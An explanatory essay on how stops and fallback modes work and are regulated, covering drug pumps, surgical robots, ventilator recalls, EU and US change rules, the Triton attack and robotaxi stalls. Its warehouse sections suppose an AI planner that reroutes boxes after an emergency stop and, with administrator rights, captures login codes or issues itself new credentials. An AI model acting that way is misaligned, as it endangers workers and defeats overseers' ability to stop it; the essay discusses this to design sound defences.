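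Suppose a sensor measures the patient's blood pressure, an algorithm calculates the dose of noradrenaline, and the pump delivers it. If the sensor comes loose, the algorithm no longer has a blood pressure reading to work from, but the patient still needs the drug.

The device has to detect a fault before it can enter its fallback mode, a defined state for when the fault ends normal operation. In the guidance's example, a device that has lost its sensor continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level and notifies the user. The nurse needs to know why the mode changed, how much of the drug the patient has received and how the patient's vital signs have changed. The fallback mode must not hinder a nurse who wants to take over. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt for details of any treatment the patient received in the meantime, so that it can still apply its safety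 limits.

Choosing the fixed dose is hard. If the sensor gives falsely low readings as it comes loose, the algorithm will raise the dose, and a fallback that kept the latest dose would preserve the error. A dose from before the fault avoids this, but it may become wrong as the patient's condition changes, so the fallback is mostly a temporary measure.

The fallback must keep the patient safe until staff can take over, and how long that takes depends on the ward. Suppose the device needs 10 seconds to detect the fault, and a nurse needs 90 seconds to arrive and another 30 to set the dose by hand, for a total of 130 seconds. If the patient's blood pressure would become dangerous 120 seconds after the drug stopped, simply cutting off the drug would fail even with a perfect alarm and a prompt nurse. A fixed dose that keeps the pressure acceptable for ten minutes would leave ample time.

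A fallback mode can't help with a fault that the device doesn't detect, so the FDA also suggests limits on the treatment itself, such as a maximum rate and a maximum total. The total should include any drug that the body hasn't yet responded to, because stopping the pump doesn't remove it from the body. A device that mixes anaesthetic gases should never supply less than 21% oxygen, about the share in ordinary air.

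Good automatic control can also hide a problem. As a patient gets worse, the pump may keep the blood pressure steady by raising the dose, so the staff don't get the pressure alarm that would otherwise have alerted them. The guidance recommends showing the current and past doses and warning the user when the device approaches its limits.

### Halting a surgical robot

A surgeon using a robot such as the da Vinci controls instruments inside the patient from a console. If the robot develops a fault, cutting all power might let an arm sink, but leaving the motors running might let the fault push an instrument through an artery. Chinzei adds that an anaesthetised patient can't move away from a hazard, and that a movement inside the body can be fatal even if it would be harmless outside.

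*Medical electrical equipment* (IEC 80601-2-77, 2019) defines a protective stop for surgical robots, distinct from an emergency stop. As with a factory robot's protective stop, work can resume easily afterwards. A person or the control system can trigger it, and where the risk requires it, the stop can also cut power to an instrument, such as the current in an electric blade. The standard includes equations for the whole system's stopping performance and for minimum distances.

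To meet the requirements for essential performance, the robot must not create an unacceptable risk if its control of motion deteriorates or if the surgeon loses information needed for the operation, such as a clear camera picture. Chinzei explains that the operators of robots for keyhole surgery have to monitor the movement continuously, and the robot has to stop quickly when one of them requests it. But the surgeon watches the inside of the body through a camera and can't see the arms outside, so the standard lets an assistant surgeon or a nurse watch for hazards from the arms and react.

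After a surgical robot's motors stop, brakes have to hold every joint in position, even in a power failure, because, as the trade site Surgical Robotics Technology explains, a few millimetres can separate a successful operation from severe harm. The team must then decide whether to resume or to take the instruments out and finish the operation another way. If a gripper has closed on tissue, they need a way to open it before they pull it out. A robot that locked in place with no manual release would be safe for a few seconds, but would then get in the team's way.

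Brakes can also fail. The German regulator BfArM reported in *Safety Information for the surgical systems da Vinci S* (2012) that an instrument arm on three da Vinci models might move uncontrollably while the system was off. The manufacturer issued new instructions for restarting during an operation and arranged an inspection of all the arm brakes.

The 2019 standard relies on a surgeon who controls or supervises the robot. Chinzei writes that it has no specific requirements for robots with some autonomy, because the field needed more experience before making such rules mandatory. A second edition is in draft, according to ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*.

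### Devices that stop without an order

Two American recalls from 2026 concern devices that can stop unexpectedly. One covers the VOCSN, a ventilator from Ventec Life Systems, which trades as React Health. According to *FDA Issues Early Alert on React Health VOCSN Ventilator Reboot Risk* (2026), a cable connector on the ventilator's internal flow sensor can come loose, and the device may then reboot and repeatedly show the alarm "System Fault 10". The problem affects every VOCSN with serial number 112786 or higher.

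By 12 August, the company had reported no serious injuries or deaths from the fault. Nobody had reported a reboot during ventilation either, and the company considered one unlikely. Even so, Recall Atlas' *VOCSN (Japan) recall (Ventec Life Systems, Oct 2026)* (2026), which copies FDA data, lists the recall as Class I, the most serious category. If a loose connector did make the ventilator reboot during use, the alarm would sound but ventilation would stop. A patient who can't breathe alone would then depend entirely on someone starting another form of ventilation at once.

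The other device is Dräger's Atlan A350XL, a workstation that anaesthetises and ventilates patients during operations. Recall Atlas' *VentStar Resus Neo. Neonatal. 25 Units per recall (Oct 2026)* (2026), a page about another Dräger product, lists a June recall of the workstation, also Class I. Some workstations reported a ventilator failure before use, while on others mechanical ventilation failed during use. A failure before use causes a delay and means the hospital needs a replacement machine, but if ventilation fails during an operation, the anaesthetist has to ventilate the patient some other way immediately.

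### Testing the fallback before sale

Before a company can sell a closed-loop device in the United States, it usually has to submit evidence to the FDA. The FDA clears many of these devices, which means it accepts them as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. New or riskier devices go through other procedures. The FDA recommends that manufacturers test all safety features, including fallback modes and alarms, and test the complete device as well as its parts.

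A useful way to test the noradrenaline pump is to connect the real device to a simulated patient. A computer calculates how the patient's blood pressure responds to the drug and sends the sensor a matching signal. Testers can then disconnect the sensor, add noise to its signal or block the pump, and check whether the device detects the fault, raises the alarm and changes to the right dose. They can also check whether the simulated blood pressure stays acceptable until a nurse could plausibly take over.

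Patients differ, so testers repeat this with simulated people who respond strongly, weakly or late to the drug, or whose response changes during treatment. They can run many more cases in a fully virtual test, where the device is simulated too. But testers can only find problems in a simulation if its model of the body allows for them. The FDA therefore recommends comparing the model's predictions with experimental or clinical data that the developers didn't use to build the model. Animal and clinical studies may still be necessary.

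The nurse is part of the fallback, so the nurse's response needs testing as well. If the instructions rely on users to recognise a dangerous situation and step in, the FDA wants evidence from tests with people that this protects patients adequately. Tests in simulated wards may not be enough, because some mistakes appear only when people use an automatic device in their normal work. They may trust it too much, check it less often or lose track of the patient's condition.

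A fallback is harder to test than a cut-off. Testers can check a radiotherapy machine's cut-off by measuring whether the beam has stopped. To test a drug pump's fallback, they have to show that the patient stays safe for as long as the handover takes and that the person taking over can do the job. The pump still needs a cut-off for cases such as a runaway overdose, but the cut-off alone doesn't protect a patient who depends on the drug.

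Both can also become outdated. The FDA recommends that manufacturers watch for changes in parts from other suppliers and check that the device still meets its specifications. For some devices, it can authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. These measures don't keep staff in practice. The guidance warns that clinicians can lose skills when a device consistently makes decisions for them, so a nurse who could easily take over in the pump's first month may struggle after five years in which it has rarely failed. The FDA suggests letting users experience failures in training. A hospital would have to repeat that training periodically, as a chemical plant repeats the proof test on a valve that seldom closes.

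## What happens to a certified stop when the system is modified

A certificate covers one configuration of a machine. In the European Union, a certificate from an outside testing body names the type of machine it applies to and is valid for at most five years. The manufacturer must tell that body about any modification that may affect the machine's conformity, and the body must approve it in an addition to the certificate. If neither the machine nor the state of the art has changed by the renewal date, the body renews the certificate without new tests.

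Most machines have only the manufacturer's own declaration that they meet safety requirements, and it applies to one model. If every change voided a declaration or certificate, a factory would need a new assessment to replace a cracked button, and owners would put off repairs. But these documents would soon no longer match the machine if they stayed valid whatever was changed, so regulators need a rule for which changes count. They have chosen quite different rules.

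### When a modified machine counts as new

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) replaces the current machinery directive from 20 January 2027. Amendments in July 2026 added provisions on AI but kept that date. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) covers a further proposal on digitalisation and common technical specifications.

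Under the regulation, a change to a machine is a substantial modification if it meets four conditions. It must be made, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. And it must require either new guards or protective devices that cannot be added without altering the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

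The definition covers software updates because it includes the words "or digital", but its last condition excludes many of them. A change can make a machine more dangerous without being substantial, for instance if a lower speed limit is enough to address the added risk. Other laws still require employers to protect their workers, but nobody has to reassess the machine's conformity.

Whoever makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A warehouse that makes such a change to its own robot has to produce a risk assessment, a technical file and a declaration of conformity. It doesn't have to repeat tests on other machines in the line that the change doesn't affect. Private users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

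Manufacturers can keep an update outside the definition by planning for it. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to address the software updates the manufacturer foresees. But for most machines the manufacturer assesses conformity alone, so nobody outside the company has to check before the sale whether the risk assessment covers those updates adequately.

The regulation is stricter when machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as deciding whether a person is too close to a robot arm. An outside body must then take part in the assessment. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation doesn't define this phrase. It could cover only models that keep learning in use, or also the far more common models that learn during development and then stay fixed. If it covers only the first kind, a company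 might avoid the outside assessment by freezing its model before the sale, and then send customers a newly trained model every month as a planned update.

Other requirements apply whether or not anyone foresaw the change. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. The control system must keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload, so an investigator can find out which version was running when a stop failed.

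### Like-for-like parts in a chemical plant

American plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals follow a rule called management of change, part of the federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which is available online in the eCFR. The employer must have written procedures for changes to the chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures that need updating, the time it requires and who must authorise it. Workers whose jobs it affects need training before the plant restarts.

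The exemption is for a replacement in kind, which OSHA defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". Suppose the valve that shuts off a reactor's feed pipe wears out, and the new one takes 12 seconds to close instead of 4. If the specification requires the valve to close within 4 seconds, the new valve is not a replacement in kind. If the specification gives only the pipe size and pressure rating, a new valve that meets both can be installed without a review, even though the reactor will receive eight more seconds of feed in an emergency.

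GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes an American industry standard that makes the same exception for changes to the shutdown system itself. Changes in staffing can also require a review. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on reorganisations, mergers and budget cuts. If a plant cuts its night shift from three operators to one, every valve still works, but the remaining operator may be at the far end of the site when an alarm signals the need for a manual stop.

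Management of change covers more changes than the EU's definition of a substantial modification, because the review happens before anyone has decided whether the risk has increased. However, the employer reviews its own change and no outside body has to approve the result, so a manager can rush the review.

### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

In the United States, a company that changes an FDA-cleared device needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 applies this test to software. An update that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the device to its cleared specification, usually needs no submission. An update that introduces a new risk of significant harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance, usually needs one. For the noradrenaline pump,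 correcting a misspelt alarm message would not need a submission, but retraining the algorithm to raise the dose faster probably would.

A company that retrains its algorithm every few months would therefore have to keep going back to the FDA. The alternative is a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

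According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the modifications, gives the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact. In the description of modifications, the pump's manufacturer might propose retraining the algorithm for two new blood-pressure sensors without changing the drug, the patient group or the maximum dose.

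The second part, the modification protocol, specifies the data for retraining, the tests, the pass marks and the way updates reach hospitals. The manufacturer can use it to protect the pump's fallback mode. The protocol could require testers to disconnect the sensor from each of 1,000 simulated patients, and to reject any version that ever takes more than ten seconds to detect the disconnection.

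The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Each new sensor may work well alone, but a nurse who swaps one for the other during treatment might trigger the fallback. The plan doesn't cover using the pump for children, so if the manufacturer later wants to do that, the ordinary test applies.

A reliable public count of AI devices with such plans is hard to find, so it is unclear how often manufacturers use them, which changes they mostly cover, and whether any update released under a plan has made a stop or fallback worse.

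### The AI Act's version

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification" but defines it differently. Under Article 3(23), it is a change after sale or first use that the provider, the company responsible for the system, did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Those requirements include a way for people to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so an unplanned update that made the button unreliable would count, even if the fix involved no new protective device.

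Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The provider may therefore be the only one to have approved the changes it plans to make.

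Neither article has applied to much so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept their wording but postponed the high-risk requirements because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

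Systems already on the market by the relevant date must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The European Union also exempts new units of an old model, as long as the design is unchanged. A company can therefore keep selling an older design without the new assessment, but may have to assess an improved one. This gives it a reason to leave the old design unchanged, or to describe its improvements as minor.

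EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to such AI. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements it must carry over include human oversight, record-keeping and incident reporting, but not Article 43. Unless the Commission goes beyond these, machines will therefore keep their own, narrower test for substantial modification.

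Many AI agents fall outside all these rules. Paying suppliers isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the office with the invoice agent could give it a new model and access to payroll without any assessment under Article 43.

### Three changes to one robot

Suppose a warehouse buys a palletising robot in 2027. The robot stacks boxes of up to 20 kilograms inside a fenced cell, and a light curtain guards the opening where finished pallets leave. Two buttons halt the arm and the conveyor that feeds it. Over the next few years, the warehouse adds better grip software, then a remote fleet scheduler, then a language-model planner that can command other machines.

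Only the EU's Machinery Regulation applies to the robot by law. The other two columns show what would happen if the warehouse borrowed the American approaches.

| Change | EU Machinery Regulation | Management of change | FDA-style plan for grip updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip software for the same boxes | No reassessment if the manufacturer planned it | Review | Covered if it passes the tests |
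| Grip software for 30-kilogram boxes | Depends on the protection it needs | Review | Not covered |
| Scheduler that starts the robot and sends driverless trucks | Reassessment | Review | Not covered |
| Planner that commands several machines | Depends on the risk assessment | Review | Not covered |
| New model from the planner's supplier | Easy to miss | Review, unless it counts as a replacement in kind | Not covered |

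The arm takes longer to stop when it carries the heavier boxes. If the stopping time rises from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 105 centimetres instead of 75. A light curtain 90 centimetres from the arm was far enough away before the update but is now too close. The warehouse could slow the arm down or move the curtain. Neither remedy adds a protective device, so the change arguably isn't substantial. If the arm's mounting needs strengthening for the heavier load, the change probably is substantial. The legal result therefore depends on how the warehouse deals with the danger, even though the danger to the person walking in is the same in both cases.

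The scheduler is a clearer case. It can start the robot from another building while a worker is clearing a jam, and its trucks drive through the opening that the light curtain guards. The warehouse needs a new scanner, connected to the safety controls, that can tell a truck from a person. If the manufacturer didn't plan for any of this, the change meets all four conditions. Whoever makes the change becomes the manufacturer of the modified system. They also have to consider whether the stop must halt the trucks, because the European Union requires a stop to halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. A scheduler that only suggested which order to pack first and left a person in the cell to press start would probably need no reassessment.

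The planner turns an instruction such as "get the six o'clock lorry out first" into commands for the robot, the trucks, the dock doors and a wrapping machine. Its installer can argue that the modification isn't substantial and that nothing needs new protection, because every machine already has its own safety controls and the planner sends only commands a human dispatcher could send.

But the planner can also combine permitted commands in an order nobody has assessed. To save time, it might open a dock door while a truck is reversing towards the edge. If preventing this requires a new interlock between the door and the truck, the warehouse needs a reassessment. The risk assessment determines whether the interlock is needed, and the company that writes it would often have to pay for the reassessment.

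The planner could also come under the AI Act without affecting any machine. If managers start using it to assign tasks to workers based on how fast each has worked, that new purpose puts it in the Act's high-risk category for employment, even if the software is unchanged.

### The update nobody in the warehouse made

The planner's language model probably runs in its supplier's data centre. If the supplier replaces it overnight with a better one, the robot, the scanner and the contract stay the same, and the only sign the next morning may be that the lorries leave earlier.

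The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of changes to installed software. A model in a data centre isn't installed on the machine, so its replacement may not appear in the robot's records. It is also unclear who carried out the modification, because the supplier changed its own service and may not know that a robot depends on it, while the warehouse did nothing.

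A management-of-change review would catch the update only if somebody told the warehouse about it. Even then, the reviewer would have to decide whether the new planning model is a replacement in kind. If the specification says only that the model must return a valid plan within five seconds, almost any modern model would qualify. The specification would also have to cover what the model must never do, and those requirements are the hardest to list.

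The EU's AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply AI models or tools for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A careful provider could use it to demand notice of every new version and the right to keep the old one for a while. The requirement doesn't mention either, so whether the provider gets them depends largely on the two companies' bargaining power.

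Suppose that after the update, the planner responds to an emergency stop by sending the waiting boxes to a second cell, whereas the old model waited. The two buttons still halt the first robot until somebody resets it by hand, so that part of the guarantee survives. But a mechanic who stopped the line to work on the shared conveyor may now face boxes arriving from the other direction. This risk arises from a new use of permissions the planner already had, with no new machines connected.

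An ability can even appear without an update. The old model might have rerouted the boxes too if someone had worded the instruction differently. In that case the system already had the ability, so a rule about modifications doesn't apply. The manufacturer still has to act if it has reason to believe its machine doesn't meet the requirements, but first somebody has to notice the problem and report it.

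### What approval in advance can and cannot cover

The case for approving changes in advance is strong, particularly for narrow systems. If every improvement needs a new submission, patients may spend months with a pump that is slow to detect a loose sensor while a better version waits for review. Advance approval also makes the manufacturer set its pass marks before it sees the results, when it has less temptation to lower them. The regulator can examine the test method once instead of reviewing a long series of similar updates.

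It is also more realistic than assuming that software stays fixed. If a company cannot legally update its product without a long delay, it may leave known faults in place, and its customers may look for unofficial fixes.

A plan can fail even on changes it covers. Suppose each grip update may lengthen the robot's stopping time by up to 2% over the previous version. Ten updates that each add the full 2% would all pass, but together they would lengthen the stopping time from 0.5 to 0.61 seconds. A person covers 91 centimetres in that time, more than the 90 centimetres between the curtain and the arm. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this. Combinations of changes are harder to check, since ten optional changes can produce 1,024 configurations, and few manufacturers will test them all.

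The more serious objection is that a change plan covers only changes someone foresaw. This matters little for an algorithm whose only output is a dose, because testers know what to measure and the pump can enforce a maximum. A language model's output may be a plan, a program or a message to another machine. Its developers can list the improvements they want, but a new version may also gain abilities that nobody listed, and the tests in the change plan will not cover them.

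One answer is to set fixed limits as well as listing changes. The warehouse could let the planner's model change freely, provided that the trucks' own safety controls always stop them when somebody opens the cell gate, whatever the planner commands. That limit would hold even if the planner gained abilities nobody had imagined, as long as it couldn't alter those controls. It wouldn't have protected the mechanic at the shared conveyor, because nobody had thought to set a limit there. The warehouse could reduce that risk by pressing the red buttons again with every new model version and watching what all the other machines do.

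## How network connections weaken a stop

The warehouse's planner could send boxes towards a mechanic only because both cells were on the same network. A connection can weaken a stop even if every machine on it behaves normally. It may let an attacker reach the stop, and a stop command sent over a network may arrive late or not at all. If a single cause halts hundreds of connected machines at once, the halted machines may themselves be a hazard.

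### A shutdown system under remote control

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Its Triconex safety controllers, sold by Schneider Electric, automatically shut down parts of the plant when conditions become dangerous. In 2017, attackers reached these controllers from the internet.

By May, the attackers had got past a poorly configured firewall into the company's office network, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022). They then moved into the network that runs the plant and on to the workstation that engineers use to program the safety controllers. They installed malware, now known as Triton, that altered the controllers' software in memory. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the malware's purpose as complete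 remote control of the safety system.

On 2 June, the malware accidentally tripped one controller and halted the refinery. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual and blamed a mechanical fault. The refinery restarted after a week, with the attackers still in its network. On the evening of 4 August, six controllers tripped, and the plant was down for ten days. E&E News reports that engineers searched more widely this time and noticed strange traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. That traffic led investigators to the malware.

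Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the attack, concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers shut the plant down by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage, according to Security Affairs. Each controller has redundant processors that check their program code against each other. On 4 August that check failed, which the FBI attributes to bugs in the malware. The controllers treated the mismatch like any other internal fault and brought the plant to a safe state.

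An American indictment of an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute alleges that the Triton malware was meant to let a refinery run unsafely while everything appeared normal (U.S. Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). If the malware had worked, the refinery might have run for months with a shutdown system that the attackers could disable at any time.

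The formula for the probability of failure on demand assumes random faults, which rarely coincide with a dangerous rise in pressure. But the investigators concluded that the attackers had also breached the plant's ordinary controls. Attackers with that access could raise the pressure and disable the shutdown at the same moment. A yearly proof test might find nothing, because the malware could let the valve close normally until the attack. The malware would also be a common cause of failure, since it works on every controller of the same model.

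### Keeping the safety system apart

E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only controllers left in "program" mode. A key switch on the controller sets this mode, so turning the key might have kept them out.

The FBI now advises plants to audit these keys and to show operators an alarm whenever a switch is in program mode. It also recommends locking the controllers in cabinets, putting them on an isolated network and never connecting the programming workstation to any other network. Managers often want data from the safety controllers, for example to plan maintenance, so the FBI suggests a one-way gateway that lets data out of the safety network but lets nothing in.

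IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for shutdown systems, has required a security risk assessment since its 2016 edition, published a year before the attack. The owner has to identify the safety system's weaknesses, the threats that could exploit them, the possible consequences and any further protection the system needs. IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial control system security, provides a method for this assessment. The owner divides the plant into zones of equipment with the same security needs and lists the connections between zones, called conduits. The safety controllers belong in their own zone, and the owner decides what may pass through each conduit.

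The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 includes a clause on remote access among its requirements for specifying a machine's safety functions. A manufacturer that wants to service a guillotine's controls over the internet should therefore account for that connection before building the machine.

IEC 62443 grades protection in security levels from 1 to 4, which look like safety integrity levels (SILs). But SIL 3 limits how often a function may fail, while security level 3 describes the skill and resources of the attackers that a zone should withstand. It doesn't measure how often such attackers will come or how often they will succeed.

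Security can also decline while the equipment stays the same, because attackers learn. In June 2018, Schneider Electric released a new version that fixed the weakness Triton had exploited. Almost four years later, the FBI warned that plants were still using older versions.

### Sending a stop through an untrusted network

On a wired machine, pressing the emergency stop opens a circuit, so a cut wire also stops the machine. A stop command sent over a network is a message that can get lost.

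IEC 61784-3, the standard for safety messages on industrial networks, uses the black-channel method. Safety software at each end of the connection checks every message. Engineers treat the network in between as a box with unknown contents and make no safety claim about it. The owner can then replace or extend the network without invalidating the safety argument, as long as the two ends stay the same. If engineers instead certified every cable, switch and radio between the button and the machine, they would have to repeat the work whenever somebody replaced a router.

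The sender numbers its messages so the receiver can tell if one is missing, repeated or out of order. Identifiers show whether a message comes from the right sender. A checksum, a number calculated from the content, reveals whether the message was damaged in transit. A four-byte checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion randomly garbled messages. A time-out detects messages that arrive too late or not at all. OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of an open specification, matches these checks to the transmission errors in the IEC standard and finds that together they cover all of them. The receiver discards any faulty message, and if there are too many errors, it switches to values that put the machine in a safe state. IEC (2021) also provides methods for estimating how many errors go undetected and relating the result to a SIL.

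These checks can't restore a lost stop command, so a wireless emergency stop uses a heartbeat. The button's transmitter keeps sending a short "all is well" message, and each valid message restarts a timer at the machine. If the timer runs out, the machine stops, whether somebody pressed the button, the battery died or a forklift blocked the signal. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives typical figures for portable control panels of 4 to 8 milliseconds between messages and a time-out below 30 milliseconds.

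### How long to wait

A short time-out stops the machine sooner but causes more false stops. Suppose a robot is sent a heartbeat every 8 milliseconds, or 450,000 an hour, and the network loses 1% of them at random. With a 24-millisecond time-out, three losses in a row stop the robot. The chance of that is one in a million for each message, so a false stop happens roughly every two hours. With a 40-millisecond time-out, only five losses in a row stop the robot, which happens about once in two and a half years.

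Radio losses usually come in bursts, however. Suppose a forklift also blocks the signal for 150 milliseconds ten times a shift.

| Time-out | How far a person walks in that time, at 1.6 m/s | False stops from random losses | False stops from the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 4 cm | One every two hours | Ten a shift |
| 40 ms | 6 cm | One in two and a half years | Ten a shift |
| 192 ms | 31 cm | Practically none | None |

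The longest time-out ends the false stops but requires another 25 centimetres between the light curtain and the robot. If the warehouse doesn't have the space, it should move the antenna or the forklift route. Living with ten false stops a shift is risky, because workers who expect false stops may restart without looking, as the Therac-25's operators did, or bypass the stop.

How much the time-out matters also depends on how fast the machine can stop. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, tested a wireless stop on a two-legged robot at Siemens. Cutting the power would make this robot fall over, so its safe state is standing still and balancing. At worst, detecting a person and processing the signal take 81 milliseconds, the time-out adds 192, and the robot needs another second to come to a standstill. The total is about 1.27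 seconds, in which a person walks two metres. Shortening the time-out to 50 milliseconds would cut that distance by 23 centimetres, while a robot that always stopped in 0.3 seconds, the fastest time they measured, would cut it by 1.12 metres.

Ding and colleagues broke the radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. The researchers haven't yet measured how often it stops for no reason, so the tests show that losing the link stops the robot, but not whether needless stops would be too frequent for factory use.

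Designers also have to plan for unusually slow messages. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024) tested a system that combined a private 5G network with another industrial radio link. A stop took 66.8 milliseconds on average and 113.5 at worst. A designer who used the average would put the light curtain about 7 centimetres too close to the machine.

A wireless stop button is even harder to keep connected when it moves around. Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, built one that a worker can carry from one robot cell to the next. It took about half a second to reconnect with a good signal and up to 5.9 seconds with a barely usable one. Until it reconnects, pressing it stops nothing in the new cell. They suggest changing cells only at a safe moment or place, or giving the button two radios so that it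 can connect to the new cell before it disconnects from the old one.

### Taxis that stop in traffic

Having a system stop when it receives no signal is a good rule only where stopping is safe. A driverless taxi that halts when it is unsure is usually safer for its passenger than one that guesses, but it may block an ambulance.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs them to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sent so many requests that the remote staff fell behind.

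Such a queue can grow suddenly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, the cars hardly wait. At 50, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after ten minutes 100 cars are standing at junctions and a new request takes two and a half minutes to reach a worker. Waymo had set its confirmation rules during its early deployment. As the fleet grew, rules that were cautious for a single car helped cause traffic jams, and Waymo acknowledged that it needed to adapt them to its current scale.

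Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, not all of them at dark traffic lights. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Requests began to pile up at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55.

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a driverless car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. The city identified 42 incidents at known locations, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considers 42 an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

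Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides, but the cars already on the road still had to get off it. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some were also blocking each other. Somebody therefore had to move them in the right order, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

The two accounts are compatible, because Waymo's 96% doesn't measure how long the cars stood still. A car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove away counts as a success. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 but declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it has per car. Without those figures, the city can't estimate what would happen with a larger fleet. The city wants the state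 to require emergency plans that scale with the number of cars, whereas Waymo sees no safety issue for the regulator to address.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These measures address dark traffic lights, but other causes can halt a fleet. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, the company paused its service there after flooded streets left several cars stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

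At least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, according to a police officer in a video cited by Reuters (2026). Police suspected a system failure. Baidu's customer service blamed network problems, according to EVMagz, but the company had not yet officially given a cause. Nobody was injured, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos showing that other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars. A car that loses its connection on a fast road must be able to reach the roadside without the network before it stops, whereas a factory robot can stand still where it is.

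### When the controlled system is already inside

Many network defences are designed to stop outside attackers from getting in. A firewall of this kind has no effect on the warehouse's planner, which is already inside the network, has a valid account, and sends commands to the robot and the trucks all day.

Login checks may not protect the stop. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers changed phone numbers in the company's contact lists to capture login codes, E&E News reports. An AI planner with administrator rights could do the same, and revoking its credentials would achieve little if it could issue itself new ones. Network zones still work if the owner puts the planner and the stop in separate zones and trusts the planner's messages no more than an unknown sender's.

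The black channel's checks are designed to catch accidental errors, so anyone who can send messages on the network can give a false message a correct checksum. Beuster and colleagues therefore add a cryptographic code that only someone with a secret key can produce. This protects against the planner as well as outsiders, as long as the planner can't get the key. But the code only proves that a stop command is genuine, and the receiver may still not obey it. On the Siemens robot, an ordinary computer that isn't built to safety standards receives the command, and the robot's own balancing software has to carry it out. Ding and colleagues don't claim that this part of the stop path is certified.

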